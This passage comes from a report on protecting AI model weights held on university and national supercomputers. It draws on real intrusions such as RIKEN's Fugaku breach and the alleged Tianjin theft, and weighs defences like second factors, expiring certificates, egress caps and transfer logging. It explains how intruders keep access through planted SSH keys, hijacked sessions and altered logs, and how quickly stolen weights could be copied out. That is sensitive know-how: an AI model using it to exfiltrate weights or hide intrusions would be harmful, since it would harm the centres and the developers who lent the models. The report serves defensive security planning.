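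NSC found that new passwords didn't necessarily get rid of the intruder. In June 2004, Nixon told NSC's users in *Yet another intrusion* (2004) that someone had stolen an account's "brand new password" and used it to get back in. NSC disconnected the whole centre while staff examined every machine, then mailed replacement passwords for at least the second time. A reset works only if users type the new password on machines the intruder doesn't control, and a centre can't check its users' computers or the other clusters they use.

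Nixon (2013) recalled in *Our Current Threat Environment* that attention settled on a 16-year-old in Uppsala. RAND would class such a person as an amateur or, at most, an opportunistic professional. Trust between the sites made up for much of the intruder's lack of money and staff.

In February 2021 the Slovak security company ESET described Kobalos, a backdoor it had found on research clusters and on servers belonging to an internet provider and a security firm. On most of the infected machines, the intruders had also replaced the SSH program with one that recorded users' credentials for other systems. ESET worked on the case with CERN's security team, which said Kobalos was in use before the 2020 mining incidents. Nobody could connect Kobalos to those incidents, and ESET couldn't determine what the operators wanted.

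Intruders can also add their own SSH keys, which still let them log in after every password is reset unless administrators also remove the keys. LCG France (2025), part of the worldwide network that processes data from CERN's particle collider, described an intrusion in which the attacker exploited a Linux flaw called PwnKit and then added SSH keys to keep access. The investigators considered it opportunistic crime and found no data theft.

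### A second login factor

After the 2020 attack, KIT identified two main weaknesses, careless handling of SSH keys and a lack of strong authentication, according to SC20's *Extending an Open-Source Federated Identity Management System for Enhanced HPC Security* (2020). Strong authentication usually requires a second factor, a separate proof of identity, so that a stolen password or key alone isn't enough to log in.

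By August 2020, KIT required a code from a phone app or a small hardware device. Such codes typically change every 30 seconds, so a code that an intruder records soon stops working. Users could then use SSH keys again. To limit the inconvenience, KIT asks for a code no more than once an hour (KIT 2020).

Edinburgh's combination of a key and a password is easier to introduce, because users need no extra app or device. Queen Mary University of London also adopted it in response to the 2020 attack. Requiring both would have stopped anyone who had copied only a key. But an intruder who controls a machine where a user keeps the key and types the password can steal both, and neither expires automatically. The combination therefore protects users much better if they keep their private keys off shared machines, as Queen Mary advises.

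Any second factor that needs a person causes trouble for automated work. Research software may log in many times a day, often overnight, to submit jobs, check on them and move data. At a meeting reported in HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020), engineers who support British researchers asked whether a second factor would be overkill, but thought it a reasonable way to keep an intruder from moving between clusters. They noted that US centres already used it widely. They also discussed ways to avoid entering codes repeatedly, such as keeping one connection open and reusing it, though an intruder on the researcher's computer may be able to use the same connection.

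*IT Security Incident* (Buchmüller and Raffeiner, 2020) describes how KIT made an exception for automation with "command keys", which work without a code but can each run only one command. Staff must approve every key. A thief who copies one gets far less access than a full login would give, but could still steal results if the key is allowed to fetch them. The approvals take staff time, and researchers have to know in advance exactly what they want to automate.

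An attacker can get past a second factor by tricking a user into revealing a current code and then using it immediately. Hardware devices that check the address of the site asking for a login are much harder to fool, but the centre has to support them and users have to carry them.

### Certificates that expire

An ordinary SSH key has no expiry date. Someone who copied one in November 2019 could still have used it in May 2020, unless its owner had replaced it. The centres therefore had to revoke keys in bulk, including many that nobody had stolen.

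A certificate solves this by adding a time limit. The user signs in to a central service, which issues a signed statement that a public key belongs to that user until a stated time. The cluster trusts the service's signature, so it doesn't need a permanent list of each user's keys. BriCS's example certificate for Isambard-AI lasts just under 12 hours. A thief who copied that certificate and its key would lose access when it expired, even if administrators never discovered the theft.

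Because their certificates expire, users have to sign in again on most working days. Expiry again causes more trouble for automated work, since a program that moves data every night can't rely on a person to renew its certificate. The scheduler runs jobs already in the queue without another login, which is convenient for researchers but also lets a thief's jobs continue after the certificate has expired. Staff who discover a theft have to cancel the user's jobs as well as block further logins.

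A certificate that expires after twelve hours is a much better defence against old stolen keys than against a thief who acts at once, because twelve hours is long enough to read and copy a model. A shorter limit would help but cause more interruptions. The service that signs the certificates also becomes a very attractive target, since anyone who controls it could create valid certificates for other users. The cluster has to stop accepting permanent keys. Otherwise, an intruder can add one during a short visit, as in the French case, and return without a certificate.

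### Signing in through a university

The engineers at the HPC-UK meeting listed certificates and federated identity among the possible remedies in 2020, and Isambard-AI now combines the two. Under federated identity, the researcher's university checks who they are and sends the cluster's sign-in service a signed confirmation. The university account's password never reaches the cluster, so an intruder there can't record it. A researcher with accounts at five centres also has fewer passwords and less reason to reuse one.

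Federated sign-in helps when people leave. A cluster may not hear for months that a visiting student has gone home, but once the university closes the student's account, the student can't use it to obtain another login certificate. Alam and colleagues combine federated sign-in with multi-factor authentication and access rights that expire. An attacker who stole a random academic's password also couldn't use it to get into Isambard-AI unless that academic belonged to a project.

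However, the cluster then depends on security at every participating university. The operator can't easily see how carefully each university checks identities or how soon it closes old accounts. If a university's login service fails, its researchers may not be able to get new certificates until it recovers. People without a suitable university account, such as some government or company researchers, need another way to prove their identity, which the operator must make equally secure.

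Federation can also recreate the problem of an SSH key used on many clusters, since a stolen university login may open every cluster that trusts the university. Such thefts are fairly common. Davenport recalls that shortly before the 2020 attack, someone tricked a payroll administrator at Bath and set the administrator's email to forward automatically. A cluster that holds sensitive models could require its own second factor after the university's check. This would give researchers one more thing to set up, but it would limit the damage from a weak login policy at one university.

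### Sessions taken over after login

Second factors, certificates and federated sign-in all check a user at the start of a session. They can't protect the user from an intruder with administrator access to the login node, or from malware on the user's laptop, because either can act through the connection after the check. Asking for another code every hour limits how long an intruder can open new connections, but it doesn't necessarily end the ones already open.

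Keeping private keys off the cluster reduces what an intruder can steal. Engström recommended SSH agent forwarding, which lets a researcher log in from one cluster to another while the private key stays on their laptop. An intruder with administrator powers on the first cluster can't copy the key, but may be able to use it through the laptop. That access ends when the researcher disconnects, so agent forwarding is still safer than storing the key on the cluster.

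Blocking outgoing SSH connections, as Bath and TU Dresden did, makes it harder for an intruder with a stolen session to move from one cluster to another. Researchers at Dresden have to move their data through dedicated transfer nodes, and some lose convenient ways of working. The block doesn't protect files on the cluster the intruder has already entered. On Isambard-AI, an intruder who hijacked any project member's session could read a model in the project's shared directory.

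## Administrator access, ageing software and management networks

An intruder who takes over a researcher's session can open only the files that the researcher has permission to open. But on Linux, which most research clusters run, an intruder with administrator access can normally read every file on a machine and inspect the memory of any running program.

Encrypting the stored files gives little protection against an administrator. A job has to decrypt the weights before it can use them, and an administrator on that compute node can then read them from memory. Similarly, whoever controls a hypervisor can usually read the memory of every virtual machine it runs. Some recent hardware can hide memory from administrators, but ordinary cluster jobs don't use it.

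How much an intruder gains depends on which machine they control.

| What the intruder controls | What they can usually reach |
|---|---|
| One user's account | That user's files and the shared files of their projects |
| A login node, as administrator | The sessions of everyone who logs in there, and any keys stored where the node can read them |
| A compute node, as administrator | The memory of every job on that node, and often other users' files on shared storage |
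| The scheduler or configuration servers | Every compute node, because these servers decide what each one runs |
| The management network | Potentially every machine, including those that are switched off |

Many shared file systems rely on the compute node to report which user is requesting a file, so an administrator on a single node can pose as any user and access that user's files. The management network can expose even more because it connects to a small second computer inside most servers, which stays on when the rest of the machine is off. An intruder who controls that computer can replace the software that enforces all the other protections.

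### The intrusion at RIKEN

Fugaku, at RIKEN's computing centre in Kobe, is Japan's fastest supercomputer, and universities and companies across the country use it. Until November 2026, a public web page showed its operating status. RIKEN found that intruders had used this page between 10 and 13 November to enter the internal network that staff use to run the machine. They took control of several servers there and planted unauthorised programs on some of them.

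The intruders took, among other things, a key that gave administrator access to the servers that make up Fugaku. The science minister, Yoshihiro Seki, disclosed this at a press conference on 17 November, according to 日本時事新聞's *富岳不正アクセス、住所や電話番号も漏えい前提に* (2026).

RIKEN's explanation of the cause has changed. In its first notice, on 16 November, it said it was still investigating the method, but it listed fixing "the exploited software vulnerability" first among its planned remedies. On 3 December it told a science ministry committee that the intruders had exploited a combination of separate settings, not a software flaw, according to GameBusiness.jp's *「富岳」不正アクセス、原因は脆弱性ではなく「設定の組み合わせ」* (2026). Installing every available patch would therefore not have kept them out.

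The times below come from RIKEN's first notice, which 日本時事新聞's *スパコン「富岳」に不正アクセス、運用を停止* (2026) sets out in detail.

| Date and time | What happened | Time since confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November | The intrusion began | – |
| 12 November | RIKEN and its contractor began investigating suspicious traffic | – |
| 13 November, 16:33 | RIKEN confirmed the intrusion | – |
| 13 November, 20:59 | It told the science ministry | 4 hours |
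| 13 November, 22:07 | It isolated the system that the intruders had used to enter | 6 hours |
| 14 November, 04:30 | It suspended Fugaku's service and blocked outside access | 12 hours |
| 14 November, 20:20 | It replaced the administrators' keys | 28 hours |
| 15 November, 10:51 | It told the other organisations in Japan's shared computing network | 42 hours |
| 15 November, 16:18 | It emailed users, stopped all jobs and cancelled every user's login key | 48 hours |
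| 16 November | It published its first notice and told the data protection regulator | 3 days |

RIKEN confirmed the intrusion on a Friday afternoon and did most of this work over a weekend. Twelve hours is a fairly short time to decide to shut down a national supercomputer. Warning users took much longer, though they needed the warning most because only they could identify which other systems their stolen keys opened. Many users first learned of the intrusion from RIKEN's email, and posts about it were circulating on X a day before the public notice, as Qian (2026) reported in *日研究所承认“富岳”超算遭非法访问*.

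The outside company that maintains Fugaku's operations systems noticed the suspicious traffic, according to *User Info of Fugaku Supercomputer May Have Been Leaked* (Jiji Press, 2026). Outsourcing may have helped with detection. But RIKEN plans to change how it divides duties with the company so that they can respond faster in an emergency, which suggests that the arrangement slowed the response. RIKEN hasn't said by how much.

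### Keys to other people's machines

The intruders collected 430 login credentials that researchers had stored in their home directories on Fugaku to reach supercomputers and cloud services elsewhere. Of these, 233 were private keys without a passphrase, so anyone with a copy could use them at once. The other 197 had passphrases, but a thief can guess at those on their own computer for as long as they like without being locked out.

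RIKEN hasn't explained how the intruders got from the operations network into the home directories, but the administrator key would have been enough. The directory owners' only mistake may have been leaving a key on a machine they trusted. The intruders of 2020 used keys left this way to spread between European centres.

Someone then tried to use some of the credentials to connect to other systems. RIKEN hasn't named these systems or said whether any attempt succeeded. It could cancel the keys to Fugaku, but users had to cancel their keys to other machines themselves, and RIKEN contacted each affected user individually to ask them to. On the day the intrusion became public, Kyoto University decided to require multi-factor authentication on its own supercomputers, according to 凤凰网's *日本顶级超算“富岳”遭入侵，4597人信息或遭泄露* (2026), which relays a Nikkei Asia report.

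The intruders also reached personal information about Fugaku's 4,222 users. RIKEN's first notice listed names, email addresses and user IDs. After using AI to help analyse its logs, RIKEN added postal addresses, employers, telephone numbers and the type of identity document each person had shown to the list. It found no sign that copies of the documents had leaked. In its second notice, on 20 November, RIKEN said it would assume the personal information had leaked. These details would help someone write a convincing fake email from RIKEN, and RIKEN warned users to expect them.

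The intruders may have taken users' research files, among other data. RIKEN says it has found no specific evidence that research results left the institute. But an intruder with administrator access can alter the records that would show copying, so a developer who had lent RIKEN unpublished weights would want stronger assurance.

### One account system for two machines

The intrusion also exposed the names and email addresses of up to 375 users of Rikyu, RIKEN's new machine for AI research. Rikyu had entered full operation on 14 October 2026, less than four weeks before the intrusion began. Its users were registered in the same authentication system as Fugaku's, so the intruders could reach their details without breaking into Rikyu.

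Such a system contains a user directory, a database of account holders and the groups they belong to. Sharing one between machines is normal, since researchers then need to register and have their identity checked only once. But the newer machine's directory is then only as secure as the older machine. Rikyu's processors and software may be up to date, but an intruder who had entered through Fugaku's status page could reach Rikyu's list of users.

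Reading a directory exposes personal information, but changing one can be far more serious because a cluster uses it to decide who may log in and which project's files they may open. Someone who could add an account to a project might be able to read its model weights without changing the file permissions. RIKEN hasn't reported any such change, and it has published no evidence that the intruders entered Rikyu. RIKEN didn't say in its first notice whether Rikyu had also been shut down.

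A centre that adds an AI machine for sensitive work could give it a separate user directory. Staff would then have to maintain two sets of accounts, and would inevitably forget to close some after people left. A reasonable compromise is to let the shared directory confirm users' identities while a smaller, separately run system decides who belongs to the sensitive projects.

### What RIKEN requires before restarting

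In early December Fugaku was still closed, and RIKEN had set no date for reopening it. RIKEN says that before reopening it will separate public services from the management network, rebuild the affected servers, redesign the network and add AI-based security measures. It has also switched off the public status page, according to ServerNews' *Из систем суперкомпьютера Fugaku украдены сотни закрытых ключей* (2026). A committee that includes outside experts will investigate, and RIKEN is preparing a wider reform plan.

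Rebuilding a compromised system is slower than removing the malicious programs that investigators have found, but it is much safer, because an intruder with administrator powers can hide ways back in, and staff can never be certain they have found them all.

RIKEN hasn't published the settings that let the intruders through, which other centres would need to check for the same mistake. Nobody has publicly identified the intruders or their purpose. They collected keys and tried to get into other systems, which suggests that they wanted to spread, but an opportunist with 233 working keys would also have tried other systems.

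A limited security budget may have been a factor, although separating a status page from an internal network is fairly cheap. Fugaku costs about 14 billion yen ($88 million) to run in the 2026 financial year, of which about 13 billion goes on electricity, utilities and other operations. RIKEN acknowledged that its spending on security was small in comparison, 凤凰网 reports. The comparison is little help in judging whether that spending was adequate, because any security budget would look small next to such a large electricity bill.

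### Software that nobody supports any more

Settings caused the breach at RIKEN, but intruders can also get in through old software. In May 2026 intruders breached Lengau, a cluster that opened in 2016 at South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing in Cape Town. The breach involved cryptocurrency-mining software, and suppliers no longer supported some of the cluster's components. Parliament later received a list of remedies.

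A supplier that has ended support for a component usually stops writing patches for it, so patching alone can't secure a machine that relies on it. The operator can replace the component, pay for extended support if the supplier offers it, or restrict who can connect to it. Cryptocurrency mining is a comparatively good outcome for the victim of a break-in, because somebody will probably notice the extra load, whereas an intruder who copies a model and leaves may go unnoticed.

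Research clusters often outlive the support for their parts. *今後のHPCIに向けて* (Hanawa, 2025), a presentation on the future of Japan's shared computing network, puts the useful life of a system at six years at most. Maintenance costs rise sharply from the seventh year, and some equipment can't be kept running and has to be replaced. Hanawa also noted that Fugaku, which opened to users in March 2021, had no planned end date. Old machines keep running because funders pay for a large machine once and may not have decided on its successor when support begins to run out, and researchers don't want a gap between the two.

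Even a supported machine can be hard to update. An administrator can often install a new operating system version on an ordinary server in an afternoon, but large clusters use specialised network hardware, storage and processors, and a new version may not work with all of them. The University of Bath had this problem in 2020, when trouble with the file system forced it to stay on an older version. An update can also require a purchase. RIKEN's *Notice on the use of single tendering procedures* (2026), published on 30 April, concerns an update to Fugaku's "security-related systems (such as operating systems)", to be bought from one supplier without competition.

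### Patching while jobs run

The most urgent patches for a shared cluster fix flaws that let an ordinary user become an administrator. A company may delay fixing such a flaw on a server that only five trusted employees can log in to, but a cluster has thousands of users.

Installing the patch usually requires restarting the machine, which kills any running jobs. Administrators can avoid killing jobs with a rolling update. They set the scheduler to stop sending new jobs to a node, wait for the current ones to finish, then restart the node with the new software and return it to service. Many compute nodes load their operating system over the network each time they start, so staff need to prepare the patched version only once.

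The longest job a cluster permits determines how long a rolling update takes. On Isambard-AI, where ordinary jobs can run for at most 24 hours, every job running when the update begins will end within a day. A cluster that allows week-long jobs may need a week, unless staff are willing to kill some of them. Rolling updates also waste some capacity, because a node with several jobs sits partly idle until the last one finishes, and a job that needs hundreds of nodes must wait until enough are ready.

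A day is a long time to leave a serious flaw open once attackers know about it. Two Japanese universities handled this problem differently in the same week of 2026. Hokkaido University's *Notice of Emergency Supercomputer Maintenance (May 1, 2026)* (2026) announced a closure of the login nodes and application servers, which lasted two and a quarter hours. Staff disconnected everyone and ended interactive sessions, but queued and running jobs continued normally. This approach disrupts researchers' work very little, but a compute node with the same flaw stays vulnerable until staff can patch it, and a malicious user may already have a job there.

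The Institute of Science Tokyo took more of its machine, TSUBAME4, out of service. It closed the login nodes at 16:05 on 30 April, reopened them at 10:00 the next day and then brought back the compute nodes in stages, finishing at 16:15. Its *Notice of Login Node and Open OnDemand Suspension* (2026) also includes instructions for requesting compensation for affected jobs. This is sensible, because staff who expect complaints about lost work may delay the next urgent patch.

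Sometimes no patch exists yet. Later in May, Hokkaido turned off five programs that researchers use to find bugs and measure performance, and said they would stay off until an official fix was ready (*Regarding Temporary Restrictions on Certain Functions Due to Supercomputer Vulnerability Mitigation*, 2026). Jobs could still run, but it became much harder for users to find out why a program had crashed.

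Some suppliers also offer live patching, which replaces the faulty part of a running operating system without a restart. This is very useful for clusters, but suppliers provide it only for some flaws and for versions they still support, so it cannot fix the unsupported parts of a machine like Lengau.

### Keeping public services off the management network

A status page needs only a few numbers, such as how many jobs are running and how many nodes are free. A server inside the cluster can send them every few minutes to a web server elsewhere. The web server then never needs to connect to the cluster or hold a password for it, and a firewall can block any connection it tries to open. An intruder who took over the web server could display false numbers, but would still be outside the cluster. The page would be a few minutes out of date, which hardly matters to someone deciding whether to submit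 a job.

Web portals are harder to separate because many centres let researchers submit jobs or open notebooks in a browser, which means the portal has to send instructions to the scheduler. This will always make a portal riskier than a page that only displays numbers, but operators can limit it to a short list of requests and make each one carry the identity of a signed-in user. An intruder who controls the portal then doesn't automatically gain administrator powers.

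In NIST's scheme, only the access zone connects directly to outside networks, but an operator may wrongly believe that its own cluster meets this condition. After the first news from RIKEN, Katsunari Yoshioka, a professor at Yokohama National University, asked whether RIKEN's important internal systems were properly isolated from those open to the internet. RIKEN has since made that separation a condition of restarting, which strongly suggests that the systems were not properly isolated before.

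Most security checks examine one setting at a time, so they can easily miss unsafe combinations of settings that each look reasonable alone. For example, one server may accept connections from a monitoring tool, while another trusts anything that comes from the first. Staff have to test whole routes by starting from the public server and finding out what it can reach. On 5 November, five days before the RIKEN intrusion began, Japan's National Cybersecurity Office warned organisations that attackers were searching public websites on a large scale, probably with the help of AI, and advised them to expose as little as possible. RIKEN hasn't said whether its intruders used AI.

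AISI's experiment with a simulated company network suggests that AI models can now find such routes for a few hundred dollars. Operators could use models to look for these routes in their own networks, ideally on a copy, because a mistake on the real network could disrupt thousands of jobs. A centre with a small staff might find this easier to arrange than a team of human testers, but it would still need people who could understand and fix the problems the model found.

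Contractors also need access to the management network, often from another city. Their connection should pass through the same extra checks as the staff's, and the centre can keep it closed except when there is work to do. But someone from the centre then has to be available to open it when something breaks at night.

### Limiting and recording administrator rights

A cluster needs administrators to repair it, but it can limit what each of them can do. Someone who helps users with failed jobs may need to see and cancel those jobs, but not to read project files. Someone who maintains the storage servers doesn't need to control the scheduler. On Isambard-AI, for example, no single administrator account gives access to every service, so an intruder who steals one account gets only part of the system.

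Time limits help protect administrators' accounts as well as ordinary users' accounts. An administrator can work from an ordinary account most of the day and request extra privileges for an hour when a task needs them, so a stolen credential would soon expire. By contrast, RIKEN took about 28 hours from confirming the intrusion to replace its administrators' keys, and the intruders had first entered three days before that. Storing administrators' keys on hardware devices, which makes them hard to copy, would be better still.

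Logs can show who did what after an intrusion, provided that the intruder can't change them. An administrator of a machine can usually edit the logs stored on it, and the intruders of 2020 had a program for doing so. The cluster should therefore send each entry immediately to a separate server, run by different people with different accounts. An intruder can still stop a machine from sending new entries, but the sudden gap is a warning if somebody is watching for it.

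A centre can require two people to approve the most sensitive actions, such as changing who can open a directory of unpublished weights. This protects against a dishonest administrator as well as a stolen account. It is hard for a small team to manage, particularly at weekends, and staff will want a way to bypass it in emergencies, which the centre can allow as long as using it alerts everybody else. Even so, a few people will usually have enough control over the hardware to defeat these measures, so a developer who lends weights to a university also has to trust those people.

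### Hiding users from one another

Better separation between ordinary users makes it harder for someone with a stolen account to collect the information and credentials that lead to greater privileges, though it doesn't stop someone who is already an administrator. Prout and colleagues wanted each user at MIT Lincoln Laboratory to feel as though they had a personal supercomputer, and they achieved this largely by changing ordinary Linux accounts.

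One of these changes hides each user's programs and jobs from other users. Linux normally shows every user the command that started each program, which can contain file and project names and sometimes a password that someone typed there. Support staff can get an exemption that lets them see everything running without becoming full administrators. Users can log in to a compute node only while they have a job on it.

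On an ordinary Linux system, a file's owner can make it readable by everyone, and people often do this in a hurry when a colleague can't open something. Prout and colleagues modified the operating system to prevent this. Researchers can still share files, but only through a group they belong to, normally one for an approved project. A hurried mistake then at worst exposes a file to the project rather than to the whole cluster. Isambard-AI's public project directories, by contrast, are convenient for open research but unsuitable for other work.

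A researcher may start a notebook or small web server without a password on a compute node, assuming that nobody else can find it. On many clusters, any other user can connect to it and may be able to act as its owner. The Lincoln Laboratory's firewall allows a new connection if the same user owns both ends, or if the connecting user belongs to the receiving program's group. Because it checks only when a connection opens, it doesn't slow the data that follows.

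Giving each node to one user at a time adds further protection, because an intruder who becomes administrator on a node finds no other user's job in its memory. This wastes little capacity if most users submit many small jobs at once, since one user's jobs can share a node. The evaluation job described earlier needed only half a node on Isambard-AI, so the other half would sit idle under this rule unless the same researcher had more work for it.

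Prout and colleagues acknowledge that users can still see the names of one another's files in shared temporary directories, though not open them, and that programs that set up connections directly over the fast network can bypass the firewall. These gaps are small compared with those left by the default settings on many clusters. Maintenance may be the larger obstacle for other universities, since a centre that modifies its operating system has to check those modifications every time it installs a patch.

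## Storage, data transfer and detecting theft

Hiding users from one another protects a model from cluster users outside the research project, but members of the project still need to share files.

### Who can read a stored model

Storage servers generally trust the node that requests a file to have checked the permissions. Guo and colleagues therefore advise operators not to connect a shared file system to machines outside the cluster's security boundary, unless the file system itself checks who each user is. For example, if a laboratory made its project directory available as a folder on an office workstation, then with many file systems whoever controlled that workstation would control every project's files.

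Because project members share access, a student who joins to draw graphs can immediately open a model that a developer lent to two named researchers. Keeping the model in a directory that only a smaller group can open prevents this, but somebody has to keep that group's membership up to date. Guo and colleagues add that file names, sizes and dates can reveal sensitive information, so people who can't open a model may still learn that the project has it.

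Copies of model weights are a bigger security problem than the original. Researchers convert weights to another format, save altered versions during training, or put a copy in their home directory for a quick test. A new copy usually takes its permissions from the user's settings and the directory it is in, so a copy of a restricted file may be open to the whole project. Some centres also automatically delete old files from their fastest storage, which leads users to move them to slower systems. Guo and colleagues give the lifetime of archived data as decades, so a university that borrows a model for a year could easily still have it on tape long after everyone who used it has left.

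BriCS keeps no backups and deletes a project's storage when the project ends. This helps remove copies of a model from the cluster, but not copies that users have taken elsewhere. Before a loan ends, staff can search for files with the same checksum as the original, which finds exact copies but misses converted ones. Searching for very large files is cruder but probably more useful for finding converted copies.

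### What encryption at rest protects

Encryption at rest means that the storage system encrypts files before writing them to disk. Cluster storage typically encrypts everything in the same way and automatically decrypts a file for any node that is allowed to read it. This protects the data when a disk leaves the building, for example when a failed disk goes back to the supplier. It does not protect against a thief with a researcher's login, because the system decrypts files for the thief just as it would for the researcher.

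Encrypting data with a separate key for each user or group stops them from reading each other's data, and Guo and colleagues recommend this where possible. They write that even an administrator can't read a user's data without the key, but this holds only until a job decrypts the weights to use them.

| Who is trying to read the weights | Same encryption for all users | Separate key for the project |
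|---|---|---|
| Someone with a stolen or discarded disk | Protected | Protected |
| Another user, when file permissions are too loose | Not protected | Protected |
| An intruder using a project member's account | Not protected | Protected only if the account can't obtain the key |
| An administrator, while no job is using the weights | Not protected | Protected if the key is kept elsewhere |
| An administrator of the compute node running the job | Not protected | Not protected |

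Encrypting the weights adds almost no protection if the key is stored beside them. Typing a passphrase for every job is safer but impractical, because the scheduler may start a job when nobody is there to type it. A separate server that automatically releases the key to approved jobs works better, but it gives staff another important machine to protect. Giving each project its own key also makes it easier to end a loan, because destroying the key makes every encrypted copy useless, including any on forgotten tapes.

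### Networks built for bulk transfer

University firewalls inspect traffic as it enters and leaves the campus. They handle thousands of short connections well, such as those made when people load web pages, but scientific data usually moves in a few very large transfers that last a long time. If a firewall can't process a transfer fast enough, it drops some of the data, and the sending computer then sharply reduces its sending rate, especially over long distances.

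The Energy Sciences Network (ESnet), which connects US research laboratories, introduced the Science DMZ in 2010 as a way around this problem, according to *Benchmarking NetBASILISK* (2021). A DMZ, or demilitarised zone, is a small network between the internet and an organisation's internal network. In a Science DMZ, the cluster's data transfer nodes bypass the ordinary firewall. Operators connect as few machines as possible to this network and configure and monitor them carefully.

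*The Petascale DTN Project* (2021) describes the transfer node as the external interface to the supercomputer's file system. Files therefore travel directly from shared storage to the outside network. Between research institutions, that network commonly runs at 100 gigabits per second or more, according to *Globus Service Enhancements for Exascale Applications and Facilities* (2025).

These networks do have protections. *HACC Cosmological Simulations* (2019) describes eight transfer nodes that Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, placed in a Science DMZ. Simple filters, fast enough not to delay the data, allowed connections only to the transfer software. Such filters keep out most uninvited traffic, but a thief with a stolen login could still connect through the permitted software. In *Protecting sensitive research data and meeting researchers needs* (2017), Duke University's staff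 acknowledged that their fast routes bypassed firewalls and intrusion prevention systems.

Researchers have tried to recover some of that protection. The NetBASILISK project at the University of Michigan set out to build network border security that could handle four 100 Gbit/s connections at once. But speed still tends to come first. *Performance Evaluation of RED-ONION* (2026) presents a new transfer system that can send a single file at the full speed of the network, but leaves for future work how different users and sites should share it.

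Some research organisations produce terabytes of data a day. At such a place, 140 gigabytes leaving overnight looks like somebody's simulation results.

### How long a stolen model takes to leave

The 70-billion-weight model is 140 gigabytes, or 1,120 gigabits. Copying it out takes about 19 minutes at 1 Gbit/s and 11 seconds at 100 Gbit/s. These are minimum times, since disks and software often can't keep up with the network. But even at a tenth of the 100 Gbit/s rate, the copy would finish in about two minutes, before anyone on a small staff could respond to an alarm.

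An operator can slow a theft by capping egress, the amount of data that leaves the data centre. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network, however they got in. The cap works even if every other defence fails, provided the intruder can't change it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of proposed controls for the highest of RAND's security levels, calls for hardware to enforce the limit. Anthropic already uses egress limits, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

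For the theft of a trillion-weight model to take at least 30 days, a university has to cap outbound data transfer at about 6 megabits per second (Mbit/s), which is slower than many home internet connections. The model takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 million megabits, and 30 days is about 2.6 million seconds.

| Model | Size at 16 bits | Time at 1 Gbit/s | Time at 100 Gbit/s | Time under the 6 Mbit/s cap | Cap needed for 30 days |
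|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 billion weights (Evo 2) | 80 GB | 11 minutes | 6 seconds | 1.2 days | 0.25 Mbit/s |
| 70 billion weights | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 11 seconds | 2.1 days | 0.43 Mbit/s |
| 1 trillion weights | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 2.7 minutes | 30 days | 6.2 Mbit/s |

The same cap gives the smaller models far less protection. RIKEN confirmed the intrusion into Fugaku three days after it began. In three days under this cap, an intruder could copy about a tenth of the trillion-weight model, or all of either smaller one. A biological design model may be among the most dangerous files on a cluster, and an intruder could copy it in little more than a day. People routinely run models at fewer than 16 bits per weight, which makes the files smaller, so an operator should base the calculation on the smallest version that would still be useful.

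A cap works best when the model is much larger than anything that legitimately needs to leave, and the SL5 standard requires other controls where it isn't. Evaluation work often meets this condition. A few thousand written answers might come to 30 megabytes, which would take about 40 seconds to transfer under the 6 Mbit/s cap. Text also compresses well, while weights generally don't, so an operator can compress the answers and set an even lower cap. Saving the model's internal activity for later study produces much more data, but researchers can analyse it on the cluster and export only the conclusions if the cluster has the software they need.

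The cap would be too low for most other science. It allows about 67 gigabytes out a day, which is 17 megabytes, or a few photographs, for each of the 4,000 people who used Isambard-AI in its first year. One terabyte of results from a climate simulation would take 15 days to transfer out, even if nobody else were using the connection.

It therefore makes sense to cap data leaving an enclave, a separately controlled part of the cluster reserved for sensitive work. Incoming data needs no cap, so researchers could still bring in a large model quickly. The cap must cover every way out, including the login nodes and the administrators' connections, since a thief needs only one uncapped route.

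Thirty days is also short compared with the 2020 intrusions, in which attackers had been in some European clusters for months before anyone responded. A quota on the total amount a project may export, which staff have to renew, would stop a slow theft as well as a fast one. It would also block honest researchers who had underestimated how much they needed to export, which would usually happen just before a deadline.

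### The alleged theft from Tianjin

In February 2026, someone offered to sell more than 10 petabytes (10,000 terabytes) of data, allegedly from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, China. The centre serves more than 6,000 clients, including defence agencies, according to Yee's CNN report, *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers*.

The seller, who used the name FlamingChina, claimed to have research on aerospace, weapons, biology and nuclear fusion. A person claiming to be the hacker later contacted Marc Hofer, a security researcher who writes the blog NetAskari. In NetAskari's *NSCC hack*, the person said they got in through a compromised remote-access system, then used a botnet, a network of machines under their control, to extract the data over about six months. They also claimed to still have access.

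In NetAskari's *China's massive data leak of military secrets*, Hofer examined samples of only a few gigabytes, less than a millionth of the claimed total, and judged them genuine. The samples included screenshots of internal directories, users' credentials and a 2025 report on weapons testing marked as secret. Dakota Cary, a consultant at the security company SentinelOne, told CNN that the samples were just what one would expect from the centre. Hofer later saw a screenshot of storage that seemed to hold roughly the claimed amount of data, but did not consider it conclusive.

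CNN couldn't verify where the data came from. The asking price varied suspiciously, from about $320 for the whole collection in an early listing to hundreds of thousands of dollars in later reports. Fliegerfaust's *Tianjin supercomputer breach*, a review of the evidence by an aerospace news site, found no announcement of a breach on the centre's website by 10 April. The samples make some kind of breach likely, but the 10-petabyte figure depends almost entirely on the seller's word.

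Taking 10 petabytes in six months would require an average transfer rate of about 5 Gbit/s, or 55 terabytes a day. Hofer doubted this could continue unnoticed and suspected help from an insider. Cary thought spreading the data across many outside servers had made an alert less likely, because defenders notice one large flow more readily than many small ones.

Whether anyone would notice depends on what the centre measures. Five Gbit/s is a twentieth of the capacity of a 100 Gbit/s connection, and alarms set separately for each destination could miss it. Comparing the total data leaving the centre each day with what its projects normally export would be much harder to evade. Even if the seller exaggerated, it would hardly matter for model weights, because a thousandth of the claimed amount would be 10 terabytes, enough for about 70 copies of the 140-gigabyte model.

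### Finding a theft among ordinary transfers

A centre that keeps poor records may never find out what was stolen. Udinmwen reported in *Hackers infiltrate Japan's former world-leading Fugaku supercomputer* (2026) that RIKEN still didn't know what had left its network more than a week after the intrusion into Fugaku began. A useful transfer log records which account sent which file, how large it was, where it went and when.

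Clusters often log file access less thoroughly than logins. NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025), the draft of its 2026 guidance for clusters, gives the management zone the highest priority for logging, followed by the access zone, with storage and compute nodes last. This order is reasonable because thousands of nodes can record the same event, and the volume of logs can slow the machine. But the centre may then know who logged in without knowing who read the weights. It could record every access to the few directories that hold sensitive models and log the rest at the usual level.

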